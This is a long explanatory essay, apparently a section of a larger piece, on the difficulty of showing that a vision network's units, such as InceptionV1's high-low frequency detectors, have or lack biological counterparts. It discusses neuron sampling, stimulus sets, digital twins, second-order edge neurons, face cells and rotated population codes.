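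How often that happens depends on how selective the neurons are. Waydo and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated selectivity from a small number of recorded cells. They calculated which levels of selectivity would make the observed responses probable, and estimated that the neurons respond to roughly half a percent of stimuli. A neuron like that has a 61% chance of responding to none of 100 images, and would then probably fail the reliability test. The medial temporal lobe lies beyond the visual areas, though, and neurons in IT are usually less selective. One that responds to a tenth of all objects would almost never fail for this reason. So the filter does little harm to a search for ordinary IT neurons, but a good deal to a search for very selective ones, which are the most likely to be unreported.

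Calcium imaging avoids some of these problems, because the microscope shows small cells as well as large ones. Ding and colleagues excluded only 0.2% of their neurons as too noisy to score. But they imaged only excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1, near the surface of the cortex, so their sample doesn't include inhibitory neurons, deeper layers or neighbouring visual areas. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that V1 holds just over half of the neurons in the mouse's visual areas, and that the secondary areas on either side hold the rest.

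Even among cells that an experiment can reach, the neurons in one recording are not independent samples, because an electrode array covers a few millimetres at most and similar neurons often sit together. Face-selective neurons in macaque IT, for instance, are concentrated in a few small patches. If a type of neuron occupied patches covering 10% of IT, the probability that three randomly placed arrays would all miss it would be about 0.9³, or 0.73, however many electrodes they had.

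A standard correction for milder clustering replaces *n* with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of neurons per cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between two neurons from the same cluster in whether they match the unit. If each of the 14 mice is treated as a cluster of about 2,400 neurons and *ρ* is only 0.01, the 33,714 neurons are worth about 1,340 independent ones, and the upper limit on *f* rises from 0.009% to about 0.2%. The 0.01 is only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for a type of this kind, but it shows that even a weak correlation can greatly raise the upper limit when the clusters are large.

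*Characterizing universal object representations* calls its reliable channels "neurons", but a channel may combine the activity of several neurons, which can hide a match with any one of them. If each channel sums five neurons, 168 channels cover 840 neurons, but each neuron's match is harder to detect. When the five contribute equally and vary independently, the channel's correlation with any one of them is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.7 between the channel and the artificial unit would therefore miss a neuron that matched the unit perfectly. The loss is smaller if neighbouring neurons have similar tuning, because the channel then resembles each of them more closely. Combining neurons can also produce false matches, a possibility that Ding and colleagues tested with electrodes.

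### One channel, many cells

Part of the difficulty is that a convolutional network reuses each channel's filter across the image. InceptionV1 therefore needs only one set of weights to detect, say, fine detail to the left of a coarse pattern anywhere in the image. In layer mixed3a, it does this at 784 positions on a 28 by 28 grid. A biological neuron has one receptive field in one place, so a brain would need at least one cell for each position to do the same job, and would have to develop each cell separately.

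This repetition helps a search because it means a useful feature is unlikely to exist in only one or two cells. If a mouse had exactly one matching neuron for each of the 784 positions, the type would make up about 0.08% of V1 across both hemispheres, and a random sample of 33,714 neurons would contain about 28 of them. In macaque V1, however, the same 784 neurons would be among 190 million, and a random sample of 33,714 would miss them all with probability 0.87. The grid is biologically arbitrary, and a macaque, which sees much finer detail than a mouse, would presumably need many more copies. Still, one copy per position is a reasonable minimum for judging how small *f* could be.

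The copies also might not cover the whole visual field. Neighbouring neurons in V1 have receptive fields in neighbouring places, so all the neurons under one microscope window respond to roughly the same part of the scene. If a mouse had high-low frequency detectors only for the ground in front of it, a window over the part of V1 that responds to the sky would contain none. One matching neuron would refute a claim of absence, but showing that an animal has the equivalent of the whole channel would require a match in every part of the visual field, and nobody has yet attempted a search on that scale.

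## Were the neurons shown the images that would have revealed a match?

An experimenter can record from a matching neuron and still fail to recognize it if none of the images shown contains the feature that excites it, because the neuron will respond weakly to all of them. The chance of detecting a match therefore depends heavily on which images the experimenter shows, and researchers usually test artificial units and biological neurons with very different images.

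### Unequal sets of images

A network unit is easy to test thoroughly. Researchers can draw its dataset examples from all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and can also calculate a stimulus for it using feature visualization. InceptionV1's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which is how much the unit's response would rise or fall with a small change to each number. Feature visualization uses the gradient at every step to adjust the image.

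Nobody can calculate the gradient of a living neuron. An experimenter could estimate it by changing one number in the image at a time, but at four images a second a single estimate would take over ten hours, and the neuron's variability would hide the effect of any one change.

Physiologists have therefore mostly shown images that they had some reason to think a neuron would respond to. As Ding and colleagues point out, the classic examples of invariance come from simple patterns such as gratings (regular stripes) in early visual areas, and from meaningful categories such as faces in later ones. Both choices leave out most possible images. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, though no sensible category includes all three.

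The choice of images also affects how researchers label a neuron. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, recorded in and around two patches of macaque IT where neurons prefer bodies. They began with 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey. For each recording channel, they then trained a model on the responses and used it to pick, from 6,857 pictures of objects, the ones it predicted would excite the channel most and least. Some objects did excite these "body" neurons, apparently because parts of them looked like parts of a monkey. A network unit that responds to the same object parts might therefore match a body neuron, even if the two seem to have nothing in common. However, the model was trained only on responses to the monkey pictures, so it could not have learned that a neuron also responded to a feature that never varied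 across them.

### The same picture, seen differently

Showing the network and the animal the same picture doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network processes pixels, while an animal's response depends on the angle the picture covers. The images in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of macaque cortex, are 14.81 degrees wide. If a 224-pixel image of that width contains a texture that repeats every eight pixels, the texture repeats about twice per degree. A macaque can see this texture easily, but a mouse would see plain grey, so it would miss the fine half of a high-low frequency pattern that used it. If the picture is too large, a small receptive field may cover the fine half or the coarse half but little of both. Digital twins can lose detail too. Ding and colleagues shrank each photograph to 64 by 36 pixels before training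 theirs. Each pixel covered about two degrees of the mouse's view, so the twins cannot describe tuning to anything finer.

Colour causes similar trouble, because networks usually learn from colour photographs and the mouse experiments used greyscale ones. A neuron that needs a colour contrast would respond weakly to greyscale images and might look unselective. Greyscale can also create a false match, since a unit that prefers red on green and a neuron that prefers green on red might be hard to tell apart without colour. Showing mice colour images on an ordinary screen would still leave out ultraviolet light, which they can see.

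A neuron's response to an image changes from moment to moment, while a standard convolutional network gives a single response per image. Wang and Ponce showed monkeys texture-like pictures and pictures of objects, each for a tenth of a second. In the posterior part of IT, the textures evoked the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the objects did from 110 milliseconds onward. An experimenter who counted only the early activity would therefore describe these neurons differently from one who counted only the late activity.

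Eye movements shift the image across the receptive field. Without correction for these shifts, a neuron that needs a pattern in one exact place may seem unreliable or tolerant of shifts. The monkeys had to keep their gaze within one degree of a central point. Training mice to do this is impractical, so Ding and colleagues estimated the shifts from pupil position. They also trained separate models on trials with little eye movement and trials with a lot, and found much the same two-part structure in both.

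Hubel and Wiesel's cats were also anaesthetised, while the mice and monkeys in these recent studies were awake. Anaesthesia can weaken the signals that return to V1 from later areas, so a neuron whose tuning depends on those signals might look simpler than it is.

### Forty-one million crops

Ding and colleagues' results help estimate how rarely a photograph contains what a given neuron responds to best. For each neuron, they searched more than 41 million patches of ImageNet photographs for any that would evoke at least 85% of the response to the MEI, and found that only 0.006% would. At a threshold of 64%, the figure was 0.17%. The lower threshold is relevant because the synthesized images that the twin predicted would evoke at least 85% seem, individually, to have evoked only about 64 to 73% in living neurons.

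The mice saw 5,100 photographs from the same collection. A neuron responds mainly to whatever falls in its receptive field, so each photograph counts as roughly one patch. At the average rates, the set would contain 0.3 patches above the higher threshold and 8.7 above the lower one.

Even the 0.3 is too optimistic for most neurons. The paper doesn't state how it combined results across neurons, but 0.006% of 41 million is about 2,460 patches, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20. If 0.006% is an average, that 37% must have averaged about 6,600 patches each, since the other 63% had 20 or fewer. The last column of the table shows what to expect for a neuron with exactly 20.

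| Number of images | Expected above 85%, average rate | Expected above 64%, average rate | Expected above 85%, neuron with 20 such patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.00005 |
| 5,100 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 0.0025 |
| 1 million | 60 | 1,700 | 0.5 |
| 41 million | 2,460 | 69,700 | 20 |

An experimenter would have to show about two million photographs to expect one such image for the neuron in the last column. At the pace of the mouse experiments, that would take three weeks without a break.

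These rates are predictions by digital twins, and they are for patches the researchers had adjusted. They cut each patch to the shape of the neuron's receptive field, but slightly smaller, and matched its brightness and contrast to the MEI. In a real photograph, many patches have low contrast, and the area around the receptive field also affects the response. The rates for whole photographs could therefore be lower, though a few patches with unusually high contrast might excite the neuron more than their adjusted versions. The rates also apply only to mouse V1. Neurons in macaque IT could be easier or harder to excite with photographs.

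Researchers may learn little by correlating a unit's responses with a neuron's over a few thousand photographs. Nearly all of those photographs excite the neuron only weakly or moderately, so the correlation mostly measures whether the two respond similarly to images that don't strongly excite the neuron. The correlation could therefore be low even if the same image excites both most strongly, or high even if different images do.

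### Why decades of recording missed a common type

Bipartite neurons seem to be so common in mouse V1 that a shortage of recorded cells cannot explain why nobody described them earlier. The type of equipment cannot fully explain it either, since Ding and colleagues found them with electrodes as well as with the microscope.

The stimuli are a better explanation. A grating has the same frequency and orientation everywhere, so it can't put fine texture in one part of a receptive field and a coarser pattern in another. An experimenter who used gratings on a bipartite neuron would probably get some response, measure a preferred orientation and frequency, and then shift the stripes to find out whether the cell was simple or complex. Earlier work on mouse V1 had suggested that neurons fall into roughly those two groups. Shifting the stripes could show how much a neuron tolerated shifts overall,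 but not that it tolerated them in only one half of its receptive field.

Photographs would not have been enough without a suitable analysis. A common way to summarize a neuron is to fit a single filter, a map of where light and dark raise its response. If a texture excites the neuron in many different positions, the texture's light and dark parts fall in different places each time and tend to cancel out, so the filter would show mainly the fixed pattern. Better models took time to develop, and in 2019 Cadena, Denfield and colleagues wrote in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that even the best models still predicted V1's responses to natural images quite poorly. That same year, several of the researchers who later found the bipartite structure published the first inception loops in mouse V1. They had recordings, digital twins and synthesized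 images, but they made only one MEI per neuron. The bipartite structure became visible only once they generated twenty images that differed as much as possible.

### Letting the responses choose the next image

An experimenter can choose new images based on a neuron's responses to earlier ones. In a method that Carlos Ponce and colleagues used in 2019, a network called a generator turns lists of numbers into images. The experimenter shows a block of a few dozen images and measures the neuron's firing rate for each. An algorithm then uses those rates to propose new lists of numbers close to those that drew the strongest responses, the generator turns them into images, and the cycle repeats. The search needs no gradient and can be quick. In Wang and Ponce's experiments with one generator, a search in V1 took about 10 blocks to achieve 80% of its eventual gain, and a search in posterior IT took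 about 22 blocks, or fewer than 900 images.

However, the search can only find images that the generator can draw. Wang and Ponce tested how much this matters by running two generators on the same neurons at the same time, mixing their images together. DeePSim mostly makes textures and can reproduce an arbitrary photograph fairly well. BigGAN was trained to make realistic pictures of objects, and when given a photograph to copy, it tended to draw an object whatever the photograph showed. The researchers counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose clearly above its level in the first two blocks.

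In V1, all ten searches with DeePSim succeeded and none of the ten with BigGAN did, although two of the BigGAN searches passed a looser statistical test. In V4, DeePSim succeeded in 37 of 38 searches and BigGAN in 20. In posterior IT the two were nearly level, at 67 and 65 out of 106. If the researchers had used only BigGAN, they might have concluded that V1 neurons had no preferred image that a search could find. In the first block, the neurons responded more to BigGAN's images than to DeePSim's, but BigGAN gave the search no good way to improve on those images.

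Even when both searches succeed, they can suggest different labels. For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird standing on grass, and the two images excited the site about equally. Wang and Ponce suggest that the site responded to a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one image and stands alone in the other. They found such local similarities across the whole set of neurons, but the effect was small. Pairs of final images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites, where 1 means identical. It is safer to say that many neurons probably respond to a shared local feature than to name the feature for any one of them.

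More than a third of the searches in posterior IT failed with each generator. Searches with the two generators tended to fail together, which suggests some of the sites were noisy or unresponsive. But searches would also fail together if neither generator could produce the neuron's preferred feature. A search can also stop before it reaches the best image. In 55 follow-up experiments, the researchers started from the final BigGAN image and changed it step by step in many directions. After strong searches, 52% of the clear tuning curves had a peak in the middle and 12% kept rising or falling in one direction. After weak searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A curve that is still rising means a better image lies further in that direction, so this is a useful check before claiming that a neuron's preferred image looks nothing like an artificial unit's.

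The same search can be run on network units, which removes much of the inequality in how units and neurons are tested. Wang and Ponce found that units in every layer, including the final object-classification layer, reached higher responses with the texture generator. Neurons in posterior IT showed no such preference on average. A richer supply of images for the network can't explain this difference, although the network's responses still had no noise or time course. The result describes averages over whole layers and brain areas, so it doesn't show that any particular unit lacks a counterpart.

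### What a digital twin brings with it

A digital twin gives the researcher a gradient again, but it is the model's gradient and only approximates the neuron's. How closely the two agree depends partly on where the model's features came from. Cadena and colleagues distinguish between models that use features from a network already trained to recognize objects and models trained entirely on neural recordings.

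Borrowing features risks circularity. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, built a twin of macaque V4 by alternating between recording and training, so the model helped choose the images for later sessions. The preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes how each image first passes through the early and middle layers of ResNet50, an object-recognition network whose weights stay fixed. Only the layers after those are trained on the monkey recordings. The twin accounted for about 60% of the predictable variance in a typical neuron, compared with about 45% for ResNet50's features alone.

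But suppose someone used such a twin to search V4 for high-low frequency detectors, which Schubert and colleagues found in ResNetV2-50, a close relative of ResNet50. If the twin synthesized an image with fine texture on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, the neuron might prefer such images, or the twin might just have inherited that preference from the network. The same ambiguity would remain with a smaller twin. Cowley and colleagues compressed theirs into models with about 5,000 times fewer parameters, but they trained those models on the large twin's predictions for 12 million images because training directly on the recordings had worked badly.

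The twins of mouse V1 are less exposed to this problem because Ding and colleagues trained them on mouse recordings from the start. The procedure also doesn't impose a bipartite structure on everything, as the simulated simple and complex cells showed. For 97 neurons, they got similar results when they repeated the synthesis with different starting points, a different model design and a different method of generating images. Their check on neurons recorded with electrodes was less independent. Their models predicted these neurons' responses better when they began with layers already trained on the microscope data (the median normalized correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.73), but such models could carry features over from the first dataset to the second.

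Showing the synthesized images to the living neuron is the best protection. If the neuron responds strongly, it doesn't matter whether the idea for the image came from the brain or from ResNet50. Such tests also show how far to trust a twin's predictions. Cowley and colleagues used their compact models to choose the best of 500,000 photographs for each V4 neuron, and also to synthesize an image for it. The models predicted that the synthesized images would evoke larger responses than the photographs. In the monkeys, the two evoked similar responses, roughly 2.4 and 2.5 times the average response to a random photograph. The models had overestimated the responses to images unlike those they were trained on.

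If the digital twins of mouse V1 overestimate the response to most exciting inputs (MEIs) in the same way, good photographs are more common than 0.006%, because the search compared every patch with the predicted response to the MEI. Ding and colleagues don't report testing the best patches in living mice, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

Testing the twin's predictions in the living neuron protects against false matches much better than against missed ones. The test uses only images selected with the twin, and a feature that the twin can't represent well won't appear in them. Missed matches are the more serious error for a claim that no counterpart exists. One remedy is to add images from other sources, including the unit's own feature visualizations at several sizes. Wang and Ponce recommend using more than one generator for a similar reason.

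Foundation models of mouse visual cortex, which appeared in 2025, let researchers use digital twins for experiments that are already over. Researchers train one large model on recordings from several mice and then fit it to a new mouse. Ding and colleagues used such a model for the MICrONS mouse, in which a consortium had recorded the responses of more than 75,000 neurons to videos and then mapped the neurons' connections. This mouse had never seen the 5,100 photographs, so the researchers ran them through its digital twin, trained a second model on the twin's predicted responses, and used the second model to synthesize images.

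Researchers tested this indirect route alongside the usual one in three living mice. Its images worked well, and sets of varied images evoked 80% of the response to the MEI in the living neurons. The two routes agreed less closely about individual neurons, with correlations of 0.66 for a neuron's bipartite score and 0.46 for how much its images varied. The MICrONS mouse itself can't be tested this way, because mapping the connections required cutting its brain into thin slices for an electron microscope. If a search among its neurons finds no match for a unit, researchers can't go back and show those neurons a better image.

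## When is a unit's tuning new?

Even when researchers record enough neurons and show them suitable images, they need a rule for deciding when a neuron's tuning is the same as a unit's. Whether the tuning of high-low frequency detectors counts as new depends on how finely the rule describes tuning. Before the mouse studies, nobody seems to have reported neurons that prefer fine detail on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. But physiologists have known since the early 1990s about neurons that respond to edges where only the contrast or texture changes, and high-low frequency detectors could belong to that family.

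### Edges without a change in brightness

Vision scientists call an edge first-order if the average brightness changes across it, and second-order if the average brightness stays the same but something else changes, such as contrast or texture. In the thesis *Responses to Envelope Patterns in Visual Cortical Neurons*, Zhou (1993) recorded from area 17 (V1) and area 18 of the cat's cortex to find out whether single neurons respond to second-order patterns. The thesis includes a report that Zhou and Curtis Baker published in *Science*.

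The stimulus was a fine grating, the carrier, whose contrast rose and fell along a much coarser wave, the envelope. It looks like bands of fine stripes separated by bands of grey. A simple version has this brightness at position *x*:

I(x) = I₀ [1 + ½(1 + cos 2πf_e x) cos 2πf_c x]

Here I₀ is the average brightness, and f_c and f_e are the frequencies of the carrier and the envelope. Multiplying two cosines gives cosines at the sum and difference of their frequencies, so the pattern contains f_c, f_c − f_e and f_c + f_e, but nothing at f_e. With a carrier of 2 cycles per degree and an envelope of 0.2, the pattern contains only 1.8, 2 and 2.2 cycles per degree. A neuron that simply adds up light and dark through a filter tuned to 0.2 cycles per degree will not respond to the bands, even though people see them easily.

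Zhou found neurons that did respond to the envelope. They also responded to ordinary gratings, and preferred the same orientation and direction of motion in both. Zhou therefore proposed that a second, nonlinear stream of processing feeds the same cells as the ordinary stream. Later recordings in cats showed that the inputs to such neurons have their own preferred orientations, with no fixed relation to the edge orientation the neuron prefers.

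The usual explanation is a three-step model called filter-rectify-filter. Small filters respond to the fine stripes, a rectifier removes the negative responses, and a larger filter compares what remains across the receptive field. Without the rectifier, the positive and negative responses would cancel. According to *Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images*, neurons consistent with this model exist in cats and monkeys. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are arranged in much the same way, since each adds the rectified outputs of fine-texture units over one side of its receptive field.

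A cat neuron of this kind might well respond to a high-low pattern. If its small filters pick up only fine stripes, they respond no more to a coarse pattern than to plain grey, so fine texture next to either would register as an edge in that stream. The coarse pattern could still affect the neuron through the ordinary stream. But the network's detectors also receive signals from units for coarse texture, and should respond less if grey replaces the coarse side. Showing fine stripes next to grey would help distinguish the cat neuron from the network's detectors. Holding the stripes still on one side and then on the other would also help. A moving envelope carries them across the whole receptive field, so the average response does not show on which side they produce the stronger response.

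The evidence from monkeys is weaker. An, Gong and colleagues (2014), in *Orientation-Cue Invariant Population Responses to Contrast-Modulated and Phase-Reversed Contour Stimuli in Macaque*, used a camera to measure small changes in the light reflected from V1 and V2, a signal that combines the activity of many neurons. They showed six anaesthetised macaques bands of random dots that differed only in contrast. With dots of 1.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), people could see the bands clearly, but the macaques' cortex gave no reliable response. With dots three times as large, the response was weak but clear, and mostly the same places responded to a given orientation as with ordinary gratings.

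That result does not require neurons specialised for second-order edges, because An and colleagues could reproduce all their measurements with a model that only adds up how much of the stimulus falls within each group of neurons' preferred frequencies and orientations. They also note that few single neurons in monkeys' early visual areas seem to respond clearly to second-order patterns. In people, *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* reports that selectivity for second-order contrast is considerably stronger in V2 and V3 than in V1. Someone who looked for the family only in primate V1 might therefore conclude that it hardly exists.

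### How much detail to ask for

A looser description finds counterparts in more animals and at earlier stages of vision:

| Description of the unit | Biological neurons that fit |
|---|---|
| Responds to some second-order pattern | Some cells even in the guinea pig's retina |
| Responds to edges where contrast or texture changes | Neurons in cat areas 17 and 18, and a few in macaque V1 and V2 |
| Prefers fine texture in one part and a coarser pattern in the other | About three quarters of mouse V1 neurons, according to digital twins |
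| The same, with little regard to the orientation of the coarse pattern | Probably not the typical mouse neuron, but nobody has tested this directly |

Ding and colleagues use two of these levels in one article. They call the invariance of their mouse neurons new, and they also place the neurons among those that respond to second-order edges. These claims are compatible because a new kind of neuron can belong to a known family.

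A description of a unit's tuning can be too detailed or too loose. If it specified every weight, no unit would have a counterpart, but nor would most neurons, even within the same mouse. If it said only "responds to an edge", a neuron that fit it could resemble any of several units in InceptionV1. A reasonable compromise is to describe the unit by whatever distinguishes it from its neighbours in the network, and then check that neurons of the same kind in two animals would match under that description. For high-low frequency detectors, the description should include at least the contrast between frequencies and the preference for a particular side, since Schubert and colleagues used these properties to identify the family.

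The word "edge" also adds a guess about what the neuron is for. If people relied on the neurons in the second row of the table to judge a contrast edge, they should give most weight to the area near the edge. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* asked people to identify the orientation of such an edge and found that they gave equal weight to all parts of the image. The neurons may still help with other tasks, but their tuning does not establish that they are used to detect edges.

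### The same preference with different invariance

Two systems can prefer the same image and still tolerate different changes to it, as simple and complex cells do. Researchers can compare tolerances directly by using metamers, which are different images that produce the same response in a given system. For a system *f*, an image *x*′ is a metamer of *x* if:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), with *x*′ ≠ *x*

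If a second system *g* has the same invariances, then *g*(*x*′) will equal *g*(*x*) as well.

In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied this test to networks for vision and hearing. They adjusted noise until the activity it produced in a chosen stage of the network nearly matched the activity for a natural image or sound. The result is called a metamer. People often could not recognise metamers made from a late stage. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognise, but still not fully recognisable. Other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers, which suggests that each network had learned some invariances of its own that the task did not require. How well a network predicted brain responses was also a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers.

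These experiments compared whole stages of networks with human judgements, so they don't show whether any particular unit has a counterpart. The varied exciting inputs from the mouse experiments apply a looser version of the same idea to one neuron, since the images must excite it strongly but need not produce identical responses. To compare a unit with a neuron, researchers could make a set of such images for each and show each set to the other system. If each set excited only the system it was made for, the two would differ in invariance even if their single best images were the same.

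The outcome also depends on what "the same response" means. In the mouse experiments, a neuron tolerates a change if its response stays high. Ding and colleagues point out that this definition may not suit IT, where neurons often respond less to an object when its size or position changes but keep their order of preference among objects. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second to a face, 30 to a hand and 10 to a chair, and all three rates halve when the pictures shrink. The neuron tolerates the change in size if tolerance means keeping the same order of preference, but not if it means keeping a high response. A unit whose response to each object is the same at every size would therefore match this neuron only if researchers defined tolerance by order of preference.

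### Units and brain regions that prefer faces

Parts of the human visual cortex respond more to faces than to anything else, and networks trained on photographs usually contain units that do the same. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, asked how much the two have in common beyond this preference. They compared 35 trained networks with existing functional MRI (fMRI) scans of eight people. These scans track blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels, here 1.8 millimetres across, each containing many thousands of neurons.

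To find face units, Dipani and Ratan Murty showed the networks the same pictures used to locate the face regions in the scans. The pictures included faces, bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to every other category by a wide margin (a t-value above 7 in each comparison). The trained networks reliably contained units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for all three, so the preferences seem to come from training.

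The main comparison used 515 photographs that all eight people had viewed three times. For each photograph, the researchers averaged the responses of a network's face units and, separately, those of the voxels in a person's face region. They then correlated the averages across photographs and corrected for noise in the scans. Between two people, the median correlation was 0.98 for the face region, 0.99 for the body region and 1.01 for the scene region (the correction can push a value slightly above 1). The network that matched the brain best fell short of this human level by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes.

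An average can hide differences among the voxels in a region, so the researchers also compared patterns of activity. They measured how much the patterns differed for each pair of photographs, and checked whether the pairs that differed most in the brain also differed most in the networks. Here the best network fell short by 0.43 for faces, 0.62 for bodies and 0.75 for scenes. Often, the matching brain region was more similar to a brain region that responds most to another category than to the network's units.

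The researchers might have selected the wrong units because of the pictures they used. When they repeated the selection with frames from colour videos, they got very different sets of units from the same networks, which is a reason to be cautious about labels like "face unit". They then dropped the labels and used 485 other photographs to search the layer for the unit that best matched each voxel. This comes closest to a search for counterparts, but it narrowed the gap only somewhat. The median shortfall was still between 0.22 and 0.26 for average responses, and between 0.50 and 0.68 for patterns.

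Some of the differences are easy to describe. Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for them in one person and one network, then tested their guesses on the other seven people, ten other networks and new photographs. Responses to human and animal faces differed more in face units than in the human face region. Body units' responses depended heavily on whether limbs were visible. The scene region responded much less when a scene included people, while scene units were less affected. Some of the other guesses failed these tests.

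The researchers also ran what they call a lesion test. They predicted each voxel's responses from weighted sums of all the units in a layer. Removing the units selective for the region's preferred category barely reduced the predictions' accuracy, but using only those units reduced it substantially, so they were neither necessary nor sufficient.

The lesion test shows that a network's useful information about faces is not confined to its face units, but it doesn't show whether any of those units has a biological counterpart. Removing the face units would do little harm if other units carried the same information, however brain-like the face units were. When only the face units are kept, some of the loss in performance could come from having fewer units.

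The larger gaps don't settle that either, because the study compares units with voxels. Averaging over a region removes most of what distinguishes its neurons, which may be part of why two people's face regions respond so similarly. A neuron in that region could respond quite differently from the average and closely match a unit in one of the networks. The study is good evidence against treating a face unit as a small model of the human face region, but it could not have detected a match with a single cell.

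### What a face cell responds to

Recordings in monkeys suggest that "face cell" is an uncertain description too. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) showed eight macaques photographs of objects in which people tend to see a face, such as a bag with two holes above a slot, and of similar objects in which people see none. Electrodes in central and anterior IT recorded from 371 sites, each picking up several neurons. Sites that preferred real faces also tended to prefer the illusory ones, as one might expect if they responded to anything that looks like a face.

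But across 200 illusory faces, people's ratings of how face-like each picture looked explained at most about 2% of the variation in a typical face site's responses. To find out what did matter, the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and showed each quarter alone. They measured selectivity as the difference between the average responses to illusory faces and to matched objects, in standard deviations. The quarters that contained the "eyes" kept 75% of the original selectivity in central IT and 78% in anterior IT, although on their own they were just parts of objects. When people rated the same quarters, only 15.5% of the difference in ratings between illusory faces and matched objects remained.

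Sharma and colleagues predicted a site's preference for illusory faces from its responses to 140 objects with no real or illusory face. They fitted a model to those responses using features from an object-recognition network, and the predicted preferences correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT. This suggests that the sites respond to more general features that are common in faces, such as round dark spots. A network unit labelled "dark spot" might then be a better counterpart for some face cells than a unit labelled "face".

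The finding is about illusory faces, and layout may matter more for real ones. Earlier experiments found that face cells respond much less when a face is scrambled into small pieces or turned upside down. The comparison also uses human ratings, and nobody knows how face-like the pictures looked to the monkeys. Still, the result makes it harder to call a network unit unlike the brain just because it relies on local cues. Dipani and Ratan Murty suggest that the units they studied depend on superficial features of the pictures, but at least some macaque face cells seem to depend on local features too.

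### Types and continua

Calling a unit's tuning new usually means that no known neuron is of the same type. This assumes that neurons come in types, which is clearer in some parts of the visual system than in others. In 2016 Thomas Baden and colleagues sorted the output cells of the mouse retina into more than 30 groups by their responses to light, and checked the groups against anatomical and genetic evidence. A neuron outside all of these groups would be new in a fairly strong sense.

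Neurons in mouse V1 don't seem to divide cleanly into simple and complex cells. Ding and colleagues gave each neuron a diversity index, which measures how much its twenty varied exciting inputs differ from one another, scaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The scores of the 10,228 neurons they measured were spread continuously between these extremes. The neurons also had intermediate scores on a separate measure, bipartite invariance, with a median of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for simulated simple cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

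Bipartite neurons can have intermediate scores on the diversity index without being a blend of simple and complex cells. A neuron that tolerates large shifts in half of its receptive field could have the same score as one that tolerates small shifts throughout. To check for a blend, the researchers modelled each neuron's images as a mixture of a fixed pattern and a shifting texture, both filling the whole receptive field. These images were less varied or less effective than those from the model with two separate parts. The bipartite structure therefore seems to be a real departure from simple and complex cells, even though no gap separates the neurons that have it from those that don't.

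Even when a computer groups the neurons, the researcher still has to make choices. Many clustering methods divide the data into as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not there are gaps between the groups. A group is more convincing evidence for a type if it reappears in other animals and with other images, or if its members also share a gene or a shape, as in the retina.

If there is no natural boundary, the fraction of neurons that match a unit depends on where the researcher puts the cutoff. A stricter cutoff makes matching neurons rarer, so a failed search is weaker evidence that none exist. Researchers can at least report how their results change with the cutoff. Dipani and Ratan Murty did this for category preferences, and the gap between networks and brains remained in all 25 combinations of unit and voxel thresholds they tried. Researchers looking for neurons that match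 a high-low frequency detector could report how many neurons pass at each level of similarity, along with how similar two neurons of the same kind are in different mice.

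## Could the brain carry the same feature in a different code?

Even if researchers recorded every neuron in a brain area, showed all the right images, and found no neuron with a given unit's tuning, the area could still represent the feature that the unit detects. It could do so through the combined activity of several neurons, none of which responds as the unit does. The absence of a matching neuron therefore doesn't show that the brain fails to represent the feature.

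### Two features and two neurons

Take a network in which the response of one unit is *x* and the response of another is *y*. For example, *x* could be the amount of fine texture on the left and *y* the amount of coarse pattern on the right. Assume that *x* and *y* vary independently across images and have the same variance, σ². The brain has two neurons, with these responses relative to their baseline firing rates:

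*a* = (*x* + *y*)/√2

*b* = (*x* − *y*)/√2

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of each neuron at σ². The correlation between neuron *a* and unit *x* is then:

corr(*a*, *x*) = (σ²/√2)/σ² = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Neuron *b* has the same correlation with *x*, so the best single neuron accounts for only half of the variance in the unit's response. But both neurons together predict it exactly:

*x* = (*a* + *b*)/√2

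If each image is a point with coordinates *x* and *y*, the brain's code has the same points but rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The distances between images stay the same. The rotation doesn't reduce precision either. If each neuron has independent noise of variance *s*², the noise in (*a* + *b*)/√2 also has variance *s*², the same as in a neuron dedicated to *x*.

For two features, a 45-degree rotation is the worst case, and the best single-neuron correlation averages 0.90 over all angles. But the problem grows with the number of features. If 100 neurons carry 100 features in a randomly rotated code, the best single neuron for a feature typically correlates with it at only about 0.28, while all 100 together still predict it exactly.

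Face cells in macaques seem to use a code of this kind. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that these cells represent a face by its position along about 50 axes, and that each cell's response is roughly proportional to the face's position along one axis. A network unit that responded only to one person's face would match none of these cells, although together they could identify that person. The unit might have a match elsewhere, because some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one particular person.

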